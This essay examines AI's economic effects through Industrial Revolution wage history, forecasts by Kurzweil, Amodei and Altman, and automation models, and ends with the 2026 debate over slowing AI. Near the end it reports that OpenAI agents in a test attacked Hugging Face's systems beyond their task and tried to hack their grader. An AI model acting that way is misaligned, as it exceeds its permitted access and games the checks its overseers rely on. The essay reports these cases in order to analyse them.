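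Businesses are adopting AI at a moderate pace. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI recently rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to be using AI. The share also does not measure how much of a firm's work the AI does.

In software, where AI is strongest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. A gap this size can arise if the rest of the work behind a release doesn't speed up. If coding is about 36 percent of that work, making it 2.8 times as fast makes the whole process 1.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. This comparison is rough because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code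 may be of little use.

The wider economy has changed even less. In a 2026 post on Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith described recent productivity growth as fairly robust but "nothing really amazing", and found no significant disruption to employment. The number of long-distance truck drivers was slightly higher than ten years earlier, even though AI had by then solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

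Smith also considers whether extra intelligence may be of limited use for many tasks, an explanation that doesn't involve bottlenecks. He quotes the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, because so much of the outcome is chance. If they are right about such tasks, a model's scores could keep rising without its work becoming more valuable. Smith replies that AI could still raise productivity a great deal, because companies can add more of it by building data centres.

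All this evidence counts against explosive economic growth in the next few years. It is much weaker evidence about the longer term, because Erdil and Besiroglu's model and Jones and Tonetti's both predict little extra growth until machines can do nearly everything.

### A series of short bursts

In November 2026 Smith returned to the question on Noahpinion and doubted that smooth progress in AI would produce a smooth rise in output. A technology usually has little economic effect until it is good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises very quickly wherever people adopt it, and stops rising fairly soon. Smith cites studies as showing this pattern for electrification (Fiszbein and colleagues, 2024) and for machines with built-in computers (Bartel, 2005). He calls the result many "little local Singularities".

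A steep capability curve could then produce almost any growth curve, depending on when different industries reach the threshold. For example, an economy might have 100 equal industries, each of which doubles its output in the year it adopts a new technology. If two industries adopt it every year, total output doubles in 50 years, and growth averages 1.4 percent a year. If twenty do, total output doubles in five years, and growth averages 15 percent a year.

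AI might bring many industries to the threshold for adoption at about the same time, since one model can write code, answer customers and read contracts. Industries that need robots would probably follow later, because manufacturers must first build the robots. The burst of growth ends when the last industry has adopted the technology, and growth then falls back unless another new technology arrives. AI could help invent that technology too, but laboratory work and long experiments would often limit the pace outside software.

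## Who gained when incomes turned upward in the Industrial Revolution

An economy can grow for decades before most of its people are better off. Optimists and pessimists about technology both cite the Industrial Revolution, because incomes eventually rose enormously but British workers may have waited a long time to benefit.

The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, which covers 169 countries up to 2022, is the usual source for the hockey-stick curve of income per person. In its data, average income worldwide, adjusted for prices, rose from a little over 1,000 dollars a year in 1820 to more than 15,000 now. Life expectancy at birth has risen from about 30 years around 1800 to about 73 today, and the share of children who die before the age of five has fallen from roughly four in ten to fewer than one in 25.

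The rise in incomes is the strongest precedent for hope among growth curves, but it explains only part of the gain in health. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising income accounted for 10 to 25 percent of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Better medicine and public health helped countries at every level of income.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right about the early decades. *Engels’ pause* (Allen 2009) compares output per worker in Britain with the real wage, meaning what a wage can buy. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Over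 the whole 120 years, output per worker rose by 177 percent and the real wage by 150 percent, so wages nearly caught up.

Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital, such as machines, housing and city infrastructure. He estimates that capital and labour were very poor substitutes at the time, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. If 100 weavers work at 100 looms and a better method lets each weaver run two, the workshop needs only 50 weavers until the owner buys more looms. Looms are now scarce and weavers plentiful, so most of the gain goes to the owner as profit. If the owner reinvests enough of that profit to have 200 looms, all 100 weavers have work again and each produces twice as much. Employers then have to compete for weavers, and wages rise.

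Household budgets suggest that workers saved nothing on average, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. As the profit rate doubled, investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century, the stock of capital had grown to the level the new technology required.

Allen fitted his model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and the model reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he removed population growth, most of the wage lag disappeared, because owners had fewer new workers to equip. Yet population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth alone can't explain the lag.

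He also concludes that wages could not have kept up with output from the start, because owners needed the extra profits to pay for investment. That conclusion depends on his model's assumption that nobody else could have supplied the savings.

### The dispute over wages

The modern argument about living standards goes back to a 1949 paper by T. S. Ashton, according to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*. Ashton concluded that real wages rose after 1820, which Eric Hobsbawm later disputed. The 12 percent figure comes from Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). After allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and other factors, Feinstein found that typical working-class families were less than 15 percent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

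Gregory Clark is the leading optimist. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he used the wages of building workers and deflated them with his own price index. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's price indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's.

Most wage records give pay per day, and nobody knows how many days a year labourers worked. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) therefore uses payments to people hired by the year, and finds that estimates based on day wages understate workers' incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Its figures probably describe annual income better, but other research suggests that the working year was getting longer, so some of the rise in incomes may be pay for extra days.

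Crafts (2020) compares these estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* and finds that Allen's own method gives a 39 percent rise in output per worker, not 46 percent.

| Estimate | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
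| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |

Workers gained more than their share according to Clark's wage series and the corrected output figures, but in Feinstein's series wages grew less than a third as much as output. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage series, and Allen notes that even Clark's series shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one.

In *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case?* (1988), Joel Mokyr inferred living standards from the consumption of some key goods instead of from wages. He estimated how the two were related between 1855 and 1900, then used earlier consumption to work out living standards back to 1790. He couldn't rule out that there had been little or no improvement by 1850. This gives the pessimists some support, but it doesn't show that living standards stagnated.

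Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but denies that this made labour's share of national income fall. An employer compares a wage with the price of what the firm sells, whereas a worker compares it with the price of food, rent and clothes. If the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change, a mill owner must sell twice as much cloth to pay the same money wage, but the weaver can buy no more bread with it. In Britain, output per worker rose by 43.9 percent between 1770 and 1840. Wages rose almost as much, by 39.8 percent, measured against the prices of what Britain produced, but by only 27.1 percent measured against the prices of what workers bought.

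On these figures, labour received 61 percent of national income in 1770 and 60 percent in 1860. The share going to profits rose from 17 to 31 percent while landowners' share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent, so those who earned profits gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Part of the benefit also went to foreign customers. Export prices fell so far relative to import prices that by 1840 the same quantity of British exports bought 44 percent fewer imports than in 1801.

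This is a serious problem for Allen's model, because its low elasticity of substitution depends on a fall in labour's share that Crafts doesn't find. The evidence better supports the role Allen gives to investment. In the estimates Crafts uses, capital per worker grew by 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year before 1830 and by about 1.6 percent a year over the next three decades, when real wages also began to rise steadily.

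Crafts explains much of the slow wage growth more simply. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, so there was little to share. Steam power had added almost nothing to national productivity before 1830, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 percent of workers. Meanwhile, the population was growing about three times as fast as it had before 1770. Crafts calculates that this population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820 in the older, Malthusian economy, but they rose by about 12 percent.

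### Weavers, towns and heights

Average wages don't show how differently workers fared. Handloom weavers did well at first because mechanised spinning made their yarn cheap (MIT Stone Center, 2026). By Crafts's figures, their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, but it was back at 75 by 1830, after factories adopted the power loom. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Threshing machines eliminated the winter earnings of many farm labourers, who rioted from 1830 to 1832. But new kinds of work also appeared, and the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

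Industrial work also drew people into towns where they died younger. Robert Woods estimated life expectancy at birth in different kinds of places, and a Bank of England presentation on technology and work reproduces his figures.

| Place | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Rural areas | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

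Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, but the national average hardly changed because a growing share of people lived in unhealthy places. Manchester's population, for example, grew from 75,000 in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. A family that moved from a village to a large town might earn more but have a life expectancy ten years shorter.

Adult height partly reflects nutrition and disease in childhood, so historians have used military records as another measure of living standards. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that average height fell among recruits born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz have since objected that these soldiers were volunteers. If tall, healthy men could find better-paid work elsewhere, fewer of them would enlist, and the average height of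 recruits would fall even if the population's did not. The town death rates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on who chose to enlist.

In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, the journalist Sarah O'Connor doubts that better wage data would settle whether industrialisation was good for workers. She quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who observed that some of the bitterest conflicts of the time were about things a cost-of-living index leaves out, such as working hours, child labour, security and independence. A weaver who moved from a cottage to a mill might earn the same wage but lose control of the working day.

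### The countries left behind

The upturn spread unevenly between countries. Angus Maddison's estimates put British income per person at about three times India's in 1820 and eleven times in 1950. By 2018 the ratio was about five. India's income per person was hardly higher in 1950 than in 1820, and China's was lower.

The ratio for 1820 is less certain than the later ones. Researchers use price levels to compare countries' incomes in a benchmark year, then use growth rates to extend those incomes backwards. Suppose one country is now ten times as rich as another, and that ratio has grown fivefold since 1820. The first country was then twice as rich in 1820. If a different price survey puts the present ratio at eight, the ratio for 1820 falls to 1.6. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares the biases of three such benchmarks. This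 uncertainty affects the size of the early gap, but not the conclusion that it widened greatly.

Historians disagree about how much Britain's growth depended on slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery and the slave trade helped finance British industry. Stanley Engerman replied that the slave trade's profits were only about half a percent of national income in 1770. Barbara Solow pointed out that the same sum equaled nearly 40 percent of investment in trade and industry. Both figures can be right, since industrial investment was still small, but neither shows how much of the profit went into factories.

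Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth tested the link differently. They used records of the compensation the government paid slave owners after abolition to compare parts of Britain with more and less slave wealth. The areas had been similar before British slaveholding expanded. By the 1830s, those with more slave wealth were less agricultural and had more cotton mills nearby. This is good evidence that slavery affected where and how fast industry grew, but not that Britain would have failed to industrialise without it.

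It is much clearer who suffered. Enslaved people in the American South grew most of the cotton for British mills, and their number rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. An average that included them along with British workers would make the early gains look much worse.

Historians also disagree about how much empire explains Europe's lead. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that imports from the Americas freed Britain from its shortage of land, and that conveniently located coal also helped. Patrick O'Brien had earlier calculated that trade with poorer regions was too small to explain much of Europe's growth. Critics of British rule in India blame the country's poverty on the taxes sent to London and the free entry of machine-made cloth, which ruined many spinners. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy puts more weight on poor soils and low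 farm yields. China fell behind without becoming a colony, so colonial rule can't be the whole explanation, though foreign wars and unequal treaties harmed China too.

### Why the gains spread in Britain

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the later improvement depended on technology creating more new jobs, as railways did, and on workers gaining enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) argues that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or with enough extra hiring in related industries. Even then, wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't press for their share. The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines would help workers, but changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

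Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, rejects the history behind this. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), he calls the fifty-year delay "at best contested". He blames bad harvests and the debts of the Napoleonic Wars for some of the slow growth in incomes. He argues that competition made firms pass on their savings through lower prices, so owners could not keep the gains for long. Prices of British manufactures fell a great deal, but cheap cotton helped a family less if it spent most of its income on food and rent.

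The first rise in wages also came too early for politics to be its likely cause. Real wages rose by about 35 percent between 1830 and 1860 by the figures Crafts uses, but Parliament did not give the vote to many urban working men until 1867, or firm legal protection to trade unions until 1871. Growth in investment and productivity fits the timing better. O'Connor suggests that unions, wider suffrage and the welfare state eventually arose in response to industrialisation. If so, they were partly a result of the growth whose benefits they helped to spread.

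A growing demand for skill did not start the rise in wages either. Clark found that the extra pay for skilled work had not changed when people began to acquire more education, and Allen reports little increase in schooling or literacy during the Industrial Revolution. Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue that industry later needed educated workers, which gave employers a reason to support public schools. That could help explain why wages kept rising, but the law that created a national system of elementary schools was passed only in 1870.

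After 1860, wages grew faster than output per worker, at 1.61 percent a year compared with 1.03 percent. Cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate contributed, though Allen thinks both mattered less than investment. Stronger unions may have contributed too.

Acemoglu and Johnson's case is much stronger for health. In the 1860s, after three decades of rising wages, life expectancy in large towns was still only 33 years, about the same as in the 1810s. Higher wages let households buy more food, but sewers and clean water supplies required town councils with the money and authority to build them, and voters willing to pay. The historian Simon Szreter credits such local action with much of the later fall in deaths, whereas the physician Thomas McKeown had credited better nutrition. Under either explanation, the earlier wage growth had not been enough to raise life expectancy in the large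 towns.

The weavers' experience also shows one difficulty with Acemoglu and Johnson's recommendation to steer technology towards work that benefits people. Mechanised spinning created hundreds of thousands of weaving jobs, and the power loom then destroyed most of them. Someone who welcomed cotton machinery in 1805 because of its effect on weavers would have had to condemn it in 1830 for the same reason.

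### The length of the delay

One measure of the delay is how long real wages took to match the growth in output per worker since 1770. In Crafts's table, which uses Allen's cost-of-living index, wages took about 28 more years to match the growth that output per worker had achieved by 1800, but only 8 or 9 more to match its growth by 1830, 1840 or 1850. Clark's wage series would give a shorter delay or none.

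Other benefits took longer. Life expectancy in large towns had barely improved a century after Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and average income in India had hardly risen after 180 years. These intervals need not be the same for other technologies, because the delay Allen describes depends on how fast people invest and how fast the population grows, and the one Acemoglu and Johnson describe depends on political power.

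A rise in the average can also come too late for the people who lost their livelihoods. A handloom weaver who was forty in 1820 would have been seventy in 1850. By then real wages had risen by a third, but more than four fifths of the jobs in the trade were gone.

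## Forecasts of abundance from AI

Ray Kurzweil, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman all expect AI to make people far healthier and richer within a few decades, much faster than steam and cotton improved life for most British workers. Their forecasts rely on growth curves to very different degrees. Each also depends on assumptions about safety, access and politics that no growth curve can support.

### Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman

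Kurzweil relies most on growth curves. He derived his date of 2045 for the singularity from the price of computing, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* he applies the same reasoning to health. He argues that biology is turning into an information technology, so medicine will start to improve as fast as computers do. He expects that by about 2030, the people most diligent about their health will gain at least a year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. But cheaper computing doesn't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. On access, he points out that mobile phones started out expensive and bad but became cheap and good. The comparison is fair for other devices, but less so for anything that needs land or a nurse's time.

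Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hardly uses a growth curve for his main claim in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for weeks. It runs in millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

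He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, he thinks a large supply of brilliant researchers could make them at least ten times as fast.

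He doubts that the factor could be a hundred, because some experiments have to follow others. If a treatment needs three year-long rounds of tests, more intelligence can't deliver it in two years, although a thousand treatments can go through testing at the same time. The argument is careful, but the evidence for the factor of ten is thin. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have had the best equipment and colleagues, which extra intelligence alone would not supply.

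Amodei's list of likely results does draw on past trends. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year, and infers that human scientists were already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would be 13 percent of today's after 100 years, and would take 148 years to fall by the 95 percent he thinks possible.

Amodei also calls a lifespan of 150 years "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. This is the weakest extrapolation in the essay. If half of all newborns die at once and the rest live to 80, life expectancy is 40. Saving those newborns raises it to 80 without anyone living past 80, and nobody can repeat that gain. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would take different methods from those that prevented early deaths. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum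 lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent.

He is less confident about who would benefit. He thinks perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years, since a vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox. For incomes, he describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person. Starting from his figure of 2,000 dollars per person, that growth gives about 5,000 dollars after five years and 12,400 after ten. Sub-Saharan Africa would therefore roughly match China's present income only at the end of the ten years, and only if its population stopped growing. He does not forecast success in politics, because he sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy or peace when it also improves propaganda and surveillance.

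Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that exponential progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, but is "one smooth curve". Any exponential looks this way at every date, so the observation can't support his claim that the takeoff has started.

Altman's case for acceleration rests instead on feedback loops. AI speeds up AI research, revenue pays for more data centres, and robots may soon build other robots. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes the forecast acceleration as the combined effect of several such loops. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would cover nearly 20,000 queries.

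Altman says the good outcome depends on first solving alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what people want in the long run, and then on superintelligence becoming cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated". thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that the essay is meant to reassure readers when the default outcome is clearly not fine. Altman does list both conditions as work still to do, but he gives no reason to expect that anyone will complete it. He predicts more definitely that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. By Allen's figures, though, British wages lagged behind output for about sixty years.

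### Wages when machines can do every task

Amodei expects people to keep earning for a while even after AI is better than them at most things. If AI does 90 percent of a job, a worker can specialise in the other 10 percent and produce far more than before. He thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) examine this change in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, wages depend on a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and investment in machines, which makes the remaining human tasks scarcer and more valuable.

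As a small example of how the race works, suppose a machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 1/2). Output and wages are measured in goods, so a wage of 1 buys what one worker could produce alone.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
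| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 90% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 36 | 30.8 | 9.5 | 31% |
| 100% | 36 | 37.0 | 1.0 | 3% |

When machines can do 90 percent of tasks but nobody builds more of them, wages fall by more than half, because there are too many workers for the few tasks that only people can do and some of them compete with machines. Building nine times as many machines raises the wage to 9.5, because the remaining human tasks now limit output. When machines can do those tasks too, output rises by a fifth and the wage falls back to 1.

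Korinek and Suh compare ordinary automation with full automation after 20 years and after 5. Output grows much faster with full automation, but wages eventually collapse. Wages may instead keep rising forever if there are always enough more complex tasks that machines can't yet do. The rise in wages from 2.6 to 9.5 in the example is therefore no evidence about what happens next, even though a worker halfway through the transition could reasonably believe the optimists had been right.

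### Who owns the machines

If wages make up 3 percent of income, how people live depends mainly on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because machines needed workers and new investment therefore raised wages. But they think his argument will hold once machines can replace workers, because investment will then no longer raise wages.

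Suppose that capital earns 20 percent a year, and that a rich family reinvests nine tenths of its return while a poorer one reinvests half. The rich family's fortune grows by 18 percent a year and the poorer family's by 10 percent, so the ratio between them rises about eightfold in 30 years. This comparison leaves out families with no capital. The World Inequality Report estimates that the poorer half of the world's people own about 2 percent of its wealth.

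Trammell and Patel expect that poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, because investors would no longer need to go there for cheap workers. They conclude that only a steeply progressive global tax on capital or its income is likely to prevent extreme inequality. Such a tax would be very hard to arrange, since any country that stays out can attract the capital. Many economists would prefer to tax consumption, because that doesn't discourage saving. A consumption tax would limit differences in how people live, but ownership of the machines, and the power that comes with it, would stay concentrated.

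Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagreed with the premise. In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), he argued that people will keep wanting things from other people and that this demand will create jobs. Altman similarly says that people are hard-wired to care about one another and don't care very much about machines. If they are right, machines will never fully replace people in some tasks, because a human singer or carer is part of what the customer wants. But such jobs need customers with money. If a few owners receive nearly all income, everyone else's wages will depend on how much those owners want to spend on human company.

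Optimists also argue that goods will become so cheap that low wages won't matter. The table already measures wages in goods, so this argument works only if something else changes. If better technology makes every worker and every machine 20 times as productive, the final wage is 20 instead of 1, and workers live very well even though they receive a tiny share of total income. If only the machines become 20 times as productive, the wage stays at 1. People earning a machine's wage would also have to compete for land with the people who own the machines, and Korinek and Suh find that shortages of such resources can deepen the fall in wages.

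Taxes and transfers are a much stronger answer. In the last row of the table, a 10 percent tax on machine income, shared equally, would give each worker 3.6. Added to the wage of 1, that is nearly twice what a worker earned in the first row. Full automation would therefore make it affordable to support everyone generously. The difficulty is political, because somebody has to impose the tax and keep collecting it. Amodei mentions a large universal basic income as one possibility, though he suspects it would be only a small part of a solution.

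### How much risk the growth is worth

Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman all recognise that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much of that risk people should accept for the sake of growth. He imagines a society that can use AI for as many years as it likes and then stop, keeping what it has gained. While AI runs, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and each year carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction.

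The answer depends on the value of a year of life with consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

Here ū sets the value of being alive at all, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Hanson set this same quantity at 1 in his model of saving. At θ = 1, where the second term becomes log c, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before. At θ = 2 each doubling is worth half as much as the last, and at θ = 3 a quarter as much.

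In Jones's model, another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should therefore stop using AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a ratio of about 6, in line with American estimates of how much people pay to avoid danger.

| θ | Best length of time to use AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
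|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

So for the same growth and the same danger, the acceptable chance of extinction is one in three at one plausible value of θ and less than one in twenty at another. The gap is even wider for a singularity. A rational society would accept any risk short of certainty to reach one if θ is 1, but at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction if θ is 2, because infinite consumption would then raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7.

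Longer life changes the calculation, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra car does. If AI could double someone's remaining life expectancy, and they cared only about years lived, they would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death. Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers mortality, even when θ is high. Amodei's medical forecast is therefore a better reason for taking risks than any forecast of income.

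But c is an average. If a tenth of the population receives all the growth, the other nine tenths gain nothing but face the same chance of extinction. The acceptable risk is much lower for them, and the model has no rule for deciding whose choice counts.

### People whose work nobody needs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they can't run without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs officials who obey orders. If AI can fill these roles, people lose the leverage they get from being able to strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate.

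Competition encourages this. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a country that protects its workers may fall behind its rivals. The losses also reinforce one another. Firms that no longer depend on people can use their wealth to influence laws in ways that make it easier to do without people. None of these steps has to look like a disaster, and each may make somebody richer.

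States funded by oil are the nearest existing example of states that don't need their people. Their governments don't rely on productive, educated taxpayers, and many pay little attention to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its people have kept control of the proceeds. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose one source of leverage. Norway's government still depended on its people as workers, officials and soldiers, though, so it is not an example of a state that doesn't need them at all.

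Shareholders and pensioners are a similar reason for doubt, since they keep their income and votes without working. This is probably because courts and parliaments protect them, and these institutions still need the cooperation of people who work. Well-aligned AI could also follow politics and negotiate on each person's behalf. Amodei imagines AI that helps citizens get everything the law entitles them to and helps dissidents organise against dictators. Such assistants could offset much of the lost leverage, but only if everyone has a good one that serves their interests. A citizen whose assistant is far weaker than the government's would still be at a disadvantage.

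The loss of influence is not inevitable, but the risk of it affects the case for transfers. Once people have lost their economic leverage, they receive a basic income only as long as those in power choose to pay it. They would be much safer if they secured ownership or legal rights while others still needed their work.

### Why speed matters

Laws take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, it grows 8-fold while a legislature spends two years on a bill. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. A law that fitted the technology when drafting began could be irrelevant by the time it took effect.

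Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up work that creates risks more than work that reduces them. Developing a more capable model may go twice as fast while safety research, a company's own deliberations and society's understanding lag behind. Larger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. A leading company would also pull further ahead. If its rival is six months behind and progress becomes four times as fast, those six months equal two years of progress at the old pace, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

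AI could also speed up safety research, including finding flaws and testing fixes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. AI would do less to speed up elections, court cases and treaties, which are slow mainly because many people have to agree.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published two months later, broadly supports this. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that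 summer. The target had nothing to do with their task, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, including China. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

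Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported a deliberate pace but warned against leaving oversight to a few companies, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. Meta had delayed a product over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

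Many critics suspected the motive behind the call for restraint. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) lists possible motives, including a wish to escape a ruinously expensive race, form a cartel or head off outside regulation. It supports a slowdown anyway, because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain, and because society already regulates banks, medicines and nuclear power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for restraint. Karpf's objection is a good reason to give public authorities the power to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

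The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors can. It also notes that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam, and nothing terrible followed. A false alarm is a fair reason to ask for better evidence next time. Some of the evidence now comes from an attack that has already happened, although it did little damage and a much larger one is only forecast.

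A slowdown also needs a way to check that everybody is slowing down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's speed limit with US-Soviet arms treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

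Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead while it slows down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models against theft. The New Indian Express contrasts this with a model of a two-player AI race in which the leader may pause while the other sprints to catch up. In that model, the player behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips shrinks. If this is right, sharing evidence of accidents with China would do more for a joint slowdown than export controls, which could still gain time if no agreement is possible.

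The first official reactions were hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook". But by November Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his first one, and an American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

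### Fourteen days

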